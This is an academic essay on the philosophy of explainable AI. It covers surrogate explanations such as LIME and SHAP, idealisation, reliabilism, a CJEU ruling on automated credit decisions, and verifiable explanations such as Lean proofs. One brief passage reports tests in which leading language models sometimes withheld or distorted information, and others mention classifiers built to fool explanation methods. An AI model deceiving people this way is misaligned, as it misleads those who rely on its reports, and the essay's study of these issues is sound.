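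Fleisher notes that Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter also compare surrogates with scientific models but draw the opposite conclusion, and doubt that most post-hoc methods other than counterfactuals can give understanding. The philosopher Andrés Páez is more optimistic. He compares the simplest surrogates, such as short rule lists, with the toy models that scientists build to study a complicated phenomenon. A toy model can teach people something even if it predicts poorly, as long as they know it is a toy. But Páez assumes that the system uses features people can interpret, and many systems do not. Another problem is that a toy model in science represents something in the world, while a surrogate represents another model, so a doctor who reads a surrogate as a description of flu is assuming that the original model is right about flu.

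Some philosophers also think that only the true parts of a model contribute to understanding, and that the false parts just make it more convenient to use. The gas law helps because it is true that attraction between molecules hardly matters at low pressure. On this view, a surrogate can still give understanding, but only if it preserves something true about the original model. The practical advice is much the same on either view, because we need evidence that the surrogate has captured a real pattern.

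Showing that surrogates can give understanding does not show that they can justify belief, whether or not understanding itself requires justification. Belkoniene (2022) argues in *The rational dimension of understanding* that it does, but some philosophers disagree. If it does, the doctor needs a reason to believe what the surrogate implies about the model before she can understand the model through it. If it does not, she might understand the model without being justified in any of her beliefs about it.

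### Telling idealisation from deception

Sullivan agrees with Fleisher that falsehood alone is not the problem. He argues that LIME is meant to provide the right kind of idealisation, but she thinks he should also ask whether it does.

Her example of a bad idealisation comes from RIVM, the Dutch health institute, which built a model of nitrogen pollution in 2021. To save computation, the model treated deposits from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres, while deposits from farms travelled much further. As a result, it attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and its developers later removed the simplification. The gas law is also false, so a good test has to explain why that idealisation is acceptable and RIVM's is not.

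Sullivan proposes evaluating an explanation in four stages. First, developers should decide what the explanation is for. Second, they should choose a method of simplifying that suits this purpose and that they can justify. Third, they should turn the method's aims into a rule and test whether the explanation satisfies it. Fourth, they should check that users understand the explanation's purpose and limits. An idealisation fails if it falls short at any stage, or if the stages do not fit together. For example, an explanation meant to help people appeal a decision could fail because its developers tested only whether people liked it.

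For the method of simplifying, she provisionally adopts the philosopher Michael Strevens's view that a good idealisation distorts only what makes no difference to the outcome. The gas law meets this standard at low pressure, where the terms physicists can add to make it more accurate contribute almost nothing. The Dutch model seems to fail it, because the distance that road pollution travels affects how much of the pollution comes from roads.

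She then considers three rules for testing AI explanations against this standard. Write b for the black box and e for the explanation:

| Rule | What the explanation has to satisfy |
|---|---|
| Mapping | b(x) = e(x) for every input x |
| Elimination | b(X − Y) = b(X), where X is the full set of features and Y is any subset of the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant |
| Probabilistic | Mapping or elimination holds with a probability above some threshold t |

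LIME and SHAP both fail the mapping rule. Sullivan cites tests in which the best feature attribution method only approached 85% agreement with the black box, and LIME often scored lower. She suggests that even 80% may be too low to show what made the difference, although a probabilistic rule might be good enough for a developer looking for bugs. A surrogate could also satisfy the mapping rule and still give the wrong reasons, the same weakness seen in Rudin's race example.

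The elimination rule deals with reasons more directly. In the two-drug model, if Shapley values are calculated against a background of no drugs, both values are zero for a patient on both drugs, so the explanation marks both as irrelevant. Removing only drug A changes the prediction from no recovery to recovery, so the explanation correctly fails the test. For a patient on A alone, B's value is also zero. Removing B changes nothing because the patient is not on it, so the explanation passes, even though adding B would reverse the prediction. A doctor deciding whether to add a drug therefore needs a different test from a doctor asking which of the patient's current drugs mattered.

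Sullivan knew of no experiment that had tested elimination. She inferred that LIME and SHAP do not reliably satisfy it, because researchers have built classifiers whose most important feature neither method shows, and because small changes to an input can greatly change some explanations. This is evidence that the methods can fail, but it doesn't establish how often they fail on models that weren't designed to fool them.

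Supporters of counterfactual explanations point out that a counterfactual cannot be false about the model, because it comes from running the model itself. Sullivan replies that many counterfactuals are true of any decision, and someone has to select a few. The selection is still a simplification, and whether it is a good one depends on its purpose.

A counterfactual meant to help people understand the model's decision can ignore how features affect one another in the world, provided that the model ignores this too. But recourse, which means telling people what they could do to get a different decision, has to take these effects into account. For example, an applicant might raise her income by $5,000 by changing jobs, and then be refused the loan because the model also counts how long she has been with her employer. Predicting such effects requires a causal model of the world, and Sullivan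 cites a review showing that most work on recourse does not try to build one. She counts this as another failure, though she thinks some methods that work with uncertain causal knowledge may succeed.

The two purposes can also conflict. If an applicant's gender was the main reason for a rejection, that fact matters a lot for understanding the decision but is useless as advice. A recourse method will pick something she can change, and she may never learn about the discrimination. Sullivan accepts this omission only if the applicant knows she is getting advice, not an account of why the model rejected her.

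She suggests, among other remedies, using several imperfect explanations together. Chemists similarly use two models of chemical bonds with incompatible assumptions, because each is good for different things. Using several explanations may also make deception harder, since attacks designed to fool LIME did not work against SHAP. But attacks designed for SHAP did affect LIME, and developers would still need a rule for weighing explanations that conflict. She suspects the approach would be more suitable for engineers who audit models than for ordinary users, who may find several explanations confusing.

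### When a shorter explanation is better

The defence of simplified explanations so far has been that their falsehoods need not ruin them. In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli goes further and argues that brevity is part of what lets people assess a decision. He argues that an explanation is often good enough for this purpose if it gives brief reasons, like those people give for their own actions, and lets people predict what the system will do. Such an explanation need not be complete or faithful to the system's calculations.

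He calls an explanation "good enough" if someone who knows the relevant standards could use it to decide whether the decision was justified. Such an explanation can show that a decision was unjustified. For example, LIME's inventors used it on a network that distinguished photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, and found that the network relied on snow in the background. "There is snow in this picture, so it is a wolf" is short, easy to follow and obviously a bad reason. Knowing every weight in the network would not help anyone see that the reason is bad, and would probably make it harder.

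Zerilli draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who says that people often predict behaviour best by adopting the "intentional stance", which means treating something as a rational agent and working out what it would do given its beliefs and desires. Someone playing chess against a computer could in principle predict its next move from its circuits or code, but it is much easier to assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, and to expect one of the best few moves available. Zerilli argues that a neural network's learned generalisations can play the role of beliefs when people predict what it will do, though he does not claim that networks literally have beliefs.

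#### Parity with human officials

Zerilli's argument from parity starts from the fact that AI systems are taking over jobs that people used to do. If a council bans tall buildings, residents ask for the two or three considerations that persuaded most of the members, such as a wish to protect the area's recreational facilities, rather than for scans of the councillors' brains. A full account of how a human brain or a neural network works would be too complicated to be of much use to residents. He argues that people should apply the same standard to both unless there is some relevant difference between them.

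This is a good argument against demanding an account of every weight from an AI system while accepting a paragraph from a judge. It is a weaker argument that the paragraph is enough. People may accept officials' reasons partly because they have other ways to check them. Lawyers can question an official, journalists can look for conflicts of interest, and a higher court can overturn the decision. A list of the features that were important to an AI system's output comes with none of these checks. But auditors can rerun an AI system with one fact changed, which they can't do with a judge. Holding both to the same overall standard therefore probably requires different checks.

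Parity also leaves it unclear how accurate an explanation must be. Zerilli says an explanation should let people predict a system's outputs significantly better than chance, and at least as well as officials' explanations let people predict officials' decisions. But he admits that nobody may be able to measure how well people's stated reasons match their real motives. If the match is poor, the standard is very low.

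#### The parole example

Zerilli describes a network that classifies prisoners by their risk of reoffending. It takes 80 pieces of information about a prisoner and passes them through three layers of 10, 40 and 4 units. He then imagines that what it has learned comes down to a few rules:

- Prisoners are high-risk if their offence is above a certain level of seriousness and they are above a certain age, and otherwise low-risk.
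- Prisoners are high-risk if they have more than a certain number of past episodes, and otherwise low-risk.
- Prisoners who have behaved well are low-risk, and others are high-risk.

If the thresholds are 8 out of 10 for seriousness and 21 for age, anyone can predict, without knowing about the 54 units, that a well-behaved 18-year-old first offender with an offence of seriousness 7 will be classed as low-risk. If the rules turned out to include the prisoner's Hispanic heritage, his lawyer could challenge the decision immediately.

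The example works less well for other prisoners. If the 18-year-old had behaved badly, two of the rules would class him as low-risk and the third would class him as high-risk. The explanation would still be brief and give recognisable reasons, but nobody could use it to predict his score. Zerilli calls the rules crude and says that such generalisations may hold only for particular decisions and contradict one another elsewhere. This is a serious qualification, because the ability to predict scores distinguishes the explanation from a plausible story.

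He also says that a real risk tool with 137 variables could be predicted from just a person's age and number of previous convictions. The 2018 study he cites, by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, found instead that a model with these two variables predicted reoffending about as accurately as the tool did. That does not show that the model predicted the tool's scores, since two equally accurate models can make mistakes about different people.

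Zerilli reaches nearly the opposite verdict from Rudin on her example of the explanation that cites race. He concedes that the explanation is somewhat misleading, but thinks it is valuable if it predicts the scores, because it reflects the correlation of age and criminal history with race. Each of them seems right about a different belief. The explanation is good evidence that the model gives black defendants higher scores, but it is no evidence that the model takes race as an input, and a defendant who claimed in court that it did would be wrong.

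#### When the short explanation is not enough

Zerilli allows several exceptions. People need a deeper explanation if the short one does not predict reliably, and engineers need one if they want to repair or improve the system. People may also deserve a full account of how very simple systems work, since what these systems do hardly resembles deliberation and a full account is easy to give.

Another exception arises when the reason is clear but nobody knows how to interpret it. The pneumonia model's reliance on asthma looked absurd until doctors considered how hospitals treated patients with asthma. In other cases, nobody can explain the correlation, and even a detailed account of the network would not show whether the decision was justified. Zerilli thinks it would be rash to dismiss such a correlation just because it is counterintuitive.

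He also recognises that some decisions depend on many features of about equal importance, so any list complete enough to predict the outcome would be long. This seems to be the hardest case for his view, which relies on explanations being both short and predictive.

Finally, Zerilli assumes that AI systems are too unsophisticated to have deceptive motives, so people can take their "reasons" in good faith. This is plausible for a network that scores prisoners, but not for recent language models. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that several leading models sometimes withheld or distorted relevant information in controlled tests. Even a simple system with no motives can mislead people if its owner designed it to fool the explanation method.

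### What a court required

In a case about a phone contract, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had to decide how much detail a person is entitled to about an automated decision. According to the court's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, by failing to give the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court responsible for enforcing that ruling then asked the CJEU what Dun & Bradstreet had to provide.

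In February 2025, the court in Luxembourg ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. The company might do this by saying how far different data would have changed the result, which is a kind of counterfactual explanation. Neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* points out that this goes further than earlier guidelines, which said only that companies did not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm.

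So the court treated some abstraction as necessary, because it wanted the customer to be able to understand and challenge the decision, and most people could do neither with a formula. This supports Zerilli's point about brevity. But the words "actually applied" support Rudin. A clear and simple account that named the wrong factor would presumably fail, even if it predicted other customers' scores well. A counterfactual that the company obtained by running its real system would be more likely to pass than a surrogate.

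The formula may still be useful to an expert. CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, reports that the Administrative Court of Vienna thought the customer was entitled to the formula behind the score, along with the data and other details. With these, an expert could recalculate the score and check whether the company's short explanation was true. According to the CJEU, a company that claims the information is a trade secret must still give it to the competent authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Someone outside the company can then at least compare the simple explanation with the real one.

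### Which belief is at stake

Rudin and Babic have the better argument when the belief is that the system used certain findings. An explanation that leaves out minor factors can support this belief, as long as it is not presented as complete, but citing something the system did not use cannot support it. An idealised surrogate is therefore acceptable here only if the user knows where it differs from the model.

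A person who wants to know whether a decision was fair needs an explanation that is both short and true. Fleisher defends idealisation, but he says that if a bank tells an applicant it rejected her because of her low income, her income must be what drove the decision. Leaving out small effects can also be a mistake. If an applicant's race changes her score by only 1%, a surrogate that ignores race might predict almost every decision correctly and still omit the fact her lawyer needs to challenge the decision.

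A simplified explanation is usually better evidence that a system is unreliable than that it is reliable. To show that the wolf classifier is unreliable, LIME only had to reveal one bad pattern, and a rough surrogate was enough for that. Showing that a classifier uses no bad patterns is much harder, because the surrogate might have left them out. If the doctor sees only three findings, all sensible, she has some reason to think that the system used sensible findings in this case, but much less reason to think that it used nothing else.

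If the doctor only wants to know whether the patient has flu, Zerilli seems right that a few reasons can be more useful than a complete account. She can assess three findings as medical evidence, however faithful they are to the system, whereas a million model weights would be no use to her. It matters more whether the explanation leaves out anything that would change her mind. If it omits a negative flu test that is in the patient's record, three true findings could make her too confident in the diagnosis.

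## Is a record of reliability enough without an explanation?

The doctor might not need to see the three findings. If careful tests show that the system is right about flu in 95% of patients, she could believe its output for the same reason she believes a thermometer's reading, without knowing how either works.

This view underlies Alex John London's comparison of AI systems with drugs. According to Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, London argued in 2019 that a hospital would miss more diseases and order more unnecessary tests if it chose a less accurate system because people could explain it. London limited this argument to fields in which researchers know little about the underlying causes.

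The philosopher Maya Krishnan reached a similar conclusion in 2020. As Buijsman describes it, she considered three reasons for wanting interpretable systems. The first is that people need to justify their belief in the outputs, and she replied that a sufficiently reliable process justifies it without any interpretation. The second is to prevent discrimination, which she thought people could detect by comparing outcomes across groups. The third is that people need to reconcile their own judgment with the system's when the two conflict. She suggested that knowing which features the system considered is enough for this. That seems to concede something to those who want explanations, since a list of features is already a modest explanation.

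### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply to medical AI a theory called computational reliabilism, which Durán first developed for computer simulations. In one of their examples, a system recommends chemotherapy doses. Durán and Jongsma say that doctors are justified in trusting a dose because the system is reliable, so nobody has to trace the calculation. They acknowledge that their theory "makes no attempts to solve" the system's opacity.

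Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, defines a reliable algorithm as one that produces true outputs most of the time. He means a tendency, and not just a good record so far. A well-made thermometer, for example, would give correct readings even in rooms where nobody has used it. People judge whether an algorithm has this tendency from what he calls reliability indicators, which come in three types:

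- **Technical performance.** Developers can compare outputs with clinical data, try the algorithm on unfamiliar cases, and use methods that have worked before. Durán also gives an example of bad indicators. The makers of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients overdoses, had tested its software too little and provided cryptic error messages and no backup safety mechanism.
- **Scientific practice.** Experts can build established concepts and theories into the algorithm and choose its data and settings with knowledge of the field.
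- **Social scrutiny.** Other researchers can debate the outputs, try to replicate them, and decide how much error is acceptable.

No single indicator is decisive, and Durán admits that he has not said how to weigh them when they conflict.

Durán's main example is baricitinib, a rheumatoid arthritis drug. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers identified it as a possible treatment using a system from the company BenevolentAI that searches a network of facts about diseases, genes and drugs. Other scientists warned that the drug might weaken patients' defences against other viruses, especially in people with poor immunity. The original team largely accepted this, and further laboratory tests supported their belief in the drug. Durán treats the debate as an indicator of the system's reliability. But the tests were also direct evidence about baricitinib, and would have been just as good if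 the drug had been chosen at random, so it is hard to say how much of the justification came from the algorithm.

Computational reliabilism avoids the problem of Norman, the clairvoyant with no evidence of his own power, because a hospital with good test results has evidence for its beliefs. Ferrario and Loi, in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, point out that internalists can accept such beliefs too. They also note that Durán and Jongsma say in one place that transparency is not always necessary and elsewhere that it is, and think the first claim fits the theory better.

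The general approach still has supporters. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed et al., 2026), a position paper with almost 50 authors, recommends that experts certify AI systems by testing their outputs instead of relying on explanations produced after the outputs.

### A high score that justifies nothing

Durán does not think a high test score is always enough. In 2016, the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to separate people convicted of or wanted for crimes from people with no convictions. Durán reports that it was right about 95% of the time. The figure he cites, an AUC of 0.954, is also a strong result, but it measures the chance that the network gives a higher score to a random photograph from the first group than to a random one from the second. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with randomly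 assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence against overfitting.

Durán nevertheless says that this network's output does not justify believing that someone is a criminal. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and Wu and Zhang did not connect facial features with any accepted theory or evidence about why people commit crimes.

This verdict is surely right, but a reliabilist may not be able to reach it. One could argue that the network isn't reliable. Durán doubts that it would do as well on a larger and more varied set of photographs, and the lack of any plausible link between faces and crime is a good reason to share his doubt. On this reading, scientific knowledge helps people tell whether a test score will hold up elsewhere. But Durán also says that Wu and Zhang would lack justification however accurate their network was. If so, reliability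 isn't enough, and believers also need a theory that makes sense of the output. Accepting that would mean conceding much to internalists and supporters of explanation. The first reading seems better, because it explains why the theory matters without giving up reliabilism.

### Which record applies to this patient?

A system's overall accuracy is an average over many kinds of case. Suppose developers test the flu system on 1,000 patients, of whom 50 also have a second respiratory infection:

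| Patients | Number | Correct outputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second infection | 950 | 920 | 96.8% |
| Second infection | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The 50 patients with a second infection are only 5% of the total, but they account for 20 of the 50 errors. If the doctor knows that her patient has a second infection, 60% is a better guide than 95%. If she doesn't know, and her patients resemble those in the test, 95% is a reasonable figure, although it is not the accuracy for either group.

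Statisticians call this the reference class problem. Reliabilists face a version of it that the philosophers Earl Conee and Richard Feldman called the generality problem in 1998. The process that produced the diagnosis can be described as the system, the system applied to patients with a second infection, or the system applied to women over 70 with a second infection. Each of these processes may have a different accuracy, and reliabilism by itself provides no rule for deciding which one determines whether the belief is justified. The doctor cannot solve the problem by choosing the narrowest class, because the accuracy for a class containing only her patient is either 100% or 0%, and she would already have to know whether the diagnosis is correct to know which.

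Narrow classes also contain fewer test cases, which makes their accuracy estimates less precise. If 950 of 1,000 outputs are correct, a standard 95% confidence interval for the overall accuracy runs from about 93.5% to 96%. If 30 of 50 are correct in the smaller group, the interval runs from about 46% to 72%. A sensible rule is to use the narrowest class that has enough results and that there is some reason to treat differently. Applying this rule requires medical judgment about which differences matter, and a record of right and wrong outputs can't supply that judgment.

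Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable in some places but not others. He cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, though journalists found that many of the claims about it were exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the judgment of local doctors. A mismatch does not prove that Watson was wrong, but a hospital in Seoul could not assume that Watson's American record would hold there.

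Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, give the example of dragonflies, which find water by looking for polarised light. This works well until they meet a pool of crude oil, which polarises light even more strongly than water, so they land in it and get stuck. The paper advises anyone who takes a reliabilist view of AI to keep checking whether a model still suits the people it serves, because populations change.

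#### Could an explanation identify the class?

If the hospital already records second infections, the developers can simply split the test results by whether patients had one, without needing an explanation. Explanations are more useful when nobody has thought of the relevant class, or when the doctor can't tell who belongs to it. For example, LIME revealed that the newsgroup classifier depended on the header word "Posting", so users could see that posts without such headers were a class they hadn't considered.

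For the second, suppose that only a slow laboratory test detects the second infection. The developers ran the test on all 1,000 patients, but the doctor cannot wait for the result. The developers found that fever was the main reason given for the output in 40 of the 50 patients with a second infection, and in only 19 of the other 950. If these patients are otherwise typical of their groups, the system is right for roughly 72% of the 59 patients with fever as the main reason, and for about 96% of the rest. A doctor who sees fever at the top of the list should therefore be much less confident in the output.

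She can therefore learn something about the class from an explanation. But in this example, fever is a sensible reason to suspect flu, and the explanation alone would have given her no reason for doubt. She knows what the explanation means only because someone recorded how often the system was right when it gave that explanation. A reliabilist can accept explanations as one more thing to test.

### When the decision also needs moral justification

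Smart and colleagues think calls for explanation are probably misplaced if the aim is epistemic justification. They argue that a well-tested image classifier can justify a belief about a bird's species just as an expert birdwatcher's eye can. They object to relying on reliability alone for decisions about people, where they say a moral justification must allow others to contest the decision and hold someone accountable for it. A prisoner who receives a high COMPAS score cannot tell the model about extenuating circumstances. The score might accurately reflect how often people in a group of 10,000 are arrested again, but it doesn't explain why this prisoner is likely to be.

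Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) respond to Durán and Jongsma in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*. They find some of the arguments compelling but point to a gap between epistemic and normative justification.

A reliabilist can agree that there is a gap but deny that explanations of the model would fill it. Smart and colleagues themselves recommend a "wrapper" of human procedures around the model's outputs. A parole board could hear new evidence, correct mistakes in the prisoner's record, and publish the error rates for different groups without knowing how the model combines its inputs. The people who chose to use the model would be accountable for that choice. An explanation would not remove the worry about groups either. "Your score is high because you are young and have four convictions" is still a generalisation about people who are young and have four convictions.

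This reply works well for many complaints, but not all. A prisoner may accept every fact in his record but object to the weight the model gave one of them. For example, he might say that his four convictions came from a single protest. He can make this objection only if he knows that the number of convictions affected his score, so the board needs at least some information about the reasons for the score.

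### An accurate system can be part of a bad decision

Buijsman objects that a system's accuracy can differ from the accuracy of the decisions people make with it. Laws often require human oversight of high-risk AI systems, so a person usually decides what to do with the output. Experiments on reliance have found that people sometimes ignore good outputs or accept bad ones.

How much this matters is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose the flu system is right 95% of the time, the doctor is right 90% of the time on her own, each answers only "flu" or "not flu", and their errors are independent. They agree and are right about 85.5% of patients, and agree and are wrong about 0.5%. They disagree about the other 14%, and what the doctor does then determines the result:

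| What the doctor does when they disagree | Accuracy of her final decisions |
|---|---|
| Always picks the wrong answer | 85.5% |
| Always keeps her own answer | 90% |
| Always accepts the system's answer | 95% |
| Always picks the right answer | 99.5% |

The system's accuracy is the same in every row. But when it disagrees with the doctor, it is right only about 68% of the time, so 95% is the wrong figure for these patients, even though the system's record supports it overall. This is both Krishnan's problem of reconciling two judgments and a reference class problem, since the doctor's opinion puts the patient in a class where the system does worse. The true figures would be different because the same patients are often difficult for both doctors and systems, so their errors are rarely independent.

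Buijsman concedes that current explanations have mostly failed to improve people's decisions. He blames their quality, because people who saw them often understood the system no better, and he thinks explanations that gave real understanding would help. He also argues that explanations help people correct mistakes over time. Someone who disputes the reasoning behind a decision needs to know what it was, and developers can make more targeted repairs if they know why a system failed. His first argument depends on evidence that better explanations would improve decisions, and that evidence is still limited.

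#### Explaining the decision instead of the system

Buijsman proposes requiring that people be able to explain the final decision, even if nobody can explain the system. Whether this is possible depends on the system's role. In one project on sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, the system proposes hypotheses and suggests which tests would reduce the uncertainty. The doctors, rather than the system, then make a diagnosis from test results they understand. At a health insurer, a system automatically approves claims with high scores and passes the others to employees, who assess them without its help and can therefore explain every rejection.

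A Swedish breast-screening trial replaced one of the usual two radiologists with an AI system. The hospital called a woman back if either the radiologist or the system flagged her scan. This arrangement saved work and detected more cancers. Doctors based any later diagnosis on further tests.

These designs are attractive, but people still have to rely on opaque outputs. If only the system flags a woman's scan, she is called back, and perhaps nobody can tell her why. In the sepsis project, doctors can explain their diagnosis from the tests they ran, but they may not notice if the system failed to suggest a test that would have changed it. Buijsman accepts that reliability can justify some automated steps, such as approving claims, so his view is closer to the reliabilists' than his paper's title suggests.

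The reliabilist's best reply to him comes from Ferrario and Loi, who suggest judging the reliability of the AI system and its user as a pair. An explanation may make the pair more accurate by helping the user catch errors, even though it does not make the system itself more accurate. On this view, a hospital should test doctors using the system with and without explanations, and keep whichever arrangement gives better results. Buijsman agrees that if an opaque system still leads to better decisions overall, there is no outcome-based objection to it.

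The reply therefore answers the part of his argument that concerns accuracy, but it makes testing harder, because a pair's reliability may change when a different doctor uses the system or the same doctor becomes less attentive. It also does not address Buijsman's other reasons for explaining decisions, such as people's interest in controlling their own lives and speaking up for themselves. Someone could care about these even if explanations did not make decisions more accurate.

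### Why a reliable model and a faithful explanation are still not enough for science

In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) accept that a model shown by tests to be reliable can justify belief in its predictions. But they argue that adding an explanation that faithfully describes the model does not justify a claim about the causes or mechanisms behind what it predicts.

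A model is reliable if it gives the same results as the real process, and an explanation of the model is faithful if it correctly describes the model. Neither shows whether the model reaches its results in the same way as the process, which a scientist needs to know before treating the explanation as an account of the process itself.

Oh and Jin develop the argument through three cases. In the first, researchers trained networks to detect Covid-19 from chest X-rays. The explanations correctly showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that indicate the left or right side of the image. The markers predicted the disease because the images of infected and uninfected patients came from different sources. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals, so ordinary testing exposed the problem.

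A record of reliability can't show whether a model detects disease or something that always accompanies disease in the test data. Suppose that sick patients lie differently from healthy ones during X-rays in every hospital where anyone can test the model. A model that detects posture will then make the same predictions as one that detects disease, and more data of the same kind will never distinguish them. Testing them on a sick patient positioned like a healthy one would. Researchers could edit an image to create such a case, or find a ward where staff position everyone identically, but they would first have to suspect that posture matters.

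The third case is a model that is right about every possible input and uses no misleading features. The two-drug model, which predicts recovery for patients who take exactly one of two drugs, shows why even this is not enough. Suppose its predictions are always correct and, according to a faithful explanation, it counts the drugs and checks whether the total is one. A researcher might conclude that either drug helps alone and that the two are toxic together, when they could instead be harmless together and cancel each other out. Either way, the model's predictions for all four combinations of drugs would be correct and the explanation would be faithful.

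Oh and Jin conclude that a researcher who was right about the mechanism would be right by luck, since her evidence would have been just as good if she had been wrong. This principle seems too strong as they state it. A 95% accurate test also looks the same when it is wrong, yet it can justify belief. If accurate models nearly always worked like the things they predict, accuracy would be good evidence of a shared mechanism. So their argument also needs a claim they take from Sullivan, that machine learning models ordinarily work quite differently from the things they predict. Their main conclusion still holds, because finding out how often the two work alike would require evidence from outside the model.

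Outside evidence could help, such as an independent theory of the phenomenon, findings from similar systems that scientists already understand, or experiments on the phenomenon itself. Researchers can also build a known causal structure into a model before training it, but then the explanation only repeats what they already knew.

Without such evidence, the explanation can at most suggest a hypothesis, which is worth testing only if some background knowledge supports it. For the two drugs, researchers could give animals a double dose of A and no B. The animals should recover if the drugs only cancel each other out, but not if two doses are toxic.

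## When does an explanation count as evidence that an output is correct?

A doctor can use an explanation that lists fever first to judge whether an output is likely to be correct if the developers have recorded how often the system is right when it gives that reason. Similarly, an explanation she finds convincing raises the probability that the output is correct only if correct outputs come with convincing explanations more often than wrong outputs do.

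Bayes' theorem gives the size of the effect:

odds after = odds before × (share of correct outputs with a convincing explanation ÷ share of wrong outputs with one)

Suppose a flu system is right about 850 of 1,000 patients and wrong about 150. If the doctor finds the explanation convincing for 90% of the correct outputs and 80% of the wrong ones, she will be convinced by 765 explanations of correct outputs and 120 of wrong ones. A convincing explanation then raises the probability that the output is correct from 85% to only about 86%. If she finds the explanation convincing for just 30% of the wrong outputs, the probability rises to about 94%.

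| Correct outputs with a convincing explanation | Wrong outputs with one | Probability correct if the explanation convinces her | Probability correct if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 85% | 85% |
| 90% | 80% | 86% | 74% |
| 90% | 30% | 94% | 45% |

In the second and third rows, an unconvincing explanation changes the probability more than a convincing one does. A developer could also make explanations worse by making them more persuasive. If the explanations in the last row were polished until they were convincing for 99% of correct outputs and 90% of wrong ones, a convincing explanation would again raise the probability to only 86%. Only experiments can show which row describes real users.

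### Why fidelity does not set the ratio

The last two rows could both describe explanations with perfect fidelity. Suppose a system makes most of its mistakes by relying on something irrelevant, like the X-ray network that depended on the word "portable". Faithful explanations would expose these mistakes, and the doctor might find only 30% of the wrong outputs convincing. Another system might make most of its mistakes on patients whose sneezing and headache come from a different illness. Its faithful explanations would list sensible findings whether it was right or wrong, so the doctor might find 80% of the wrong outputs convincing.

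*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls the second kind of mistake "plausible but wrong". It also describes outputs that are "right for the wrong reason", such as a correct diagnosis that a doctor might reject because its explanation is bad. These account for the 10% of correct outputs that fail to convince her.

Fidelity still affects the ratio. Suppose the explanations in the last row show the system's real reasons only half the time, and otherwise list sensible findings that always convince the doctor. She would then find 95% of the correct outputs and 65% of the wrong ones convincing, and the probability that an output is correct after a convincing explanation would fall from 94% to 89%. Low fidelity can therefore hide bad reasons, but raising it helps only if the system's mistakes come from reasons the doctor can recognise as bad.

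### Explanations that users can check

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer. Their main example is a system that says whether there is a path through a maze. If it answers yes and draws a path, the user can check whether the path crosses a wall. A wrong "yes" can never come with a valid path, so a valid path proves that the answer is correct. Even if the system guessed the answer from the overall look of the maze and a separate program drew the path afterwards, the path would be just as good as evidence, though unfaithful to how the system reached its answer.

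This works because checking a path is much faster than finding one. Computer scientists study many problems of this kind, such as colouring a map-like network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Even in a maze, though, a drawn path can confirm only that a way through exists. If the drawn path crosses a wall, there may still be another path, and a system that answers "no" has no path to draw.

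If users can check answers, the system's overall accuracy matters much less. Fok and Weld imagine an image classifier that is right only 10% of the time but lets people see when it is right. Someone who is 80% accurate alone would reach 82% by accepting the verified answers and classifying the rest themselves, and someone who is 50% accurate would reach 55%.

The same kind of explanation can let people check one answer but not another. When a system gives Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace, it can highlight the supporting sentence in a trusted encyclopedia, and the reader needs nothing else. When a system classifies a film review as positive, it can highlight praise for the special effects, but the reviewer may end by calling the film terrible. To check the classification, the reader has to read the whole review, which the system was supposed to make unnecessary.

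Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanations let people verify the AI's answers. In the five cases where they did, people working with the AI were more accurate than either alone. In the other 24, Fok and Weld found no such gain that they could credit to the explanations. This supports their theory only moderately, for two reasons. They classified studies whose results were already public. Also, all five successes involved solving mazes or answering questions, so some other feature of those tasks might explain the pattern.

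Most high-stakes decisions are more like the film review than the maze. Nobody can verify today whether a prisoner will reoffend next year, because the outcome depends partly on things that haven't happened yet. The flu diagnosis is in between. Three symptoms don't verify it, but if the system pointed to a positive laboratory test the doctor had overlooked, she could check the result in seconds.

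### Machine-checked proofs

A mathematical proof that a computer has checked is the extreme case of a verifiable explanation. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI models can write proofs so that a computer can check that every step follows from the previous ones. If the proof passes, a mathematician can believe the theorem however the model found it, even if the model tried thousands of bad ideas first and its account of the search is entirely false.

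Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what the author says it means, because a model could prove a slightly different theorem from the one intended. But this check usually requires reading a short statement and its definitions, not a long proof.

In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, its model wrote a Lean version of every argument. Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean versions never used "sorry", the word Lean users write to skip a step.

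The much larger October release, of 722 manuscripts, was more mixed. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a formal version. OpenAI warned that some of the other results could contain problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. A day after the release, OpenAI removed three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. We can't infer much about the overall error rate from one day of corrections.

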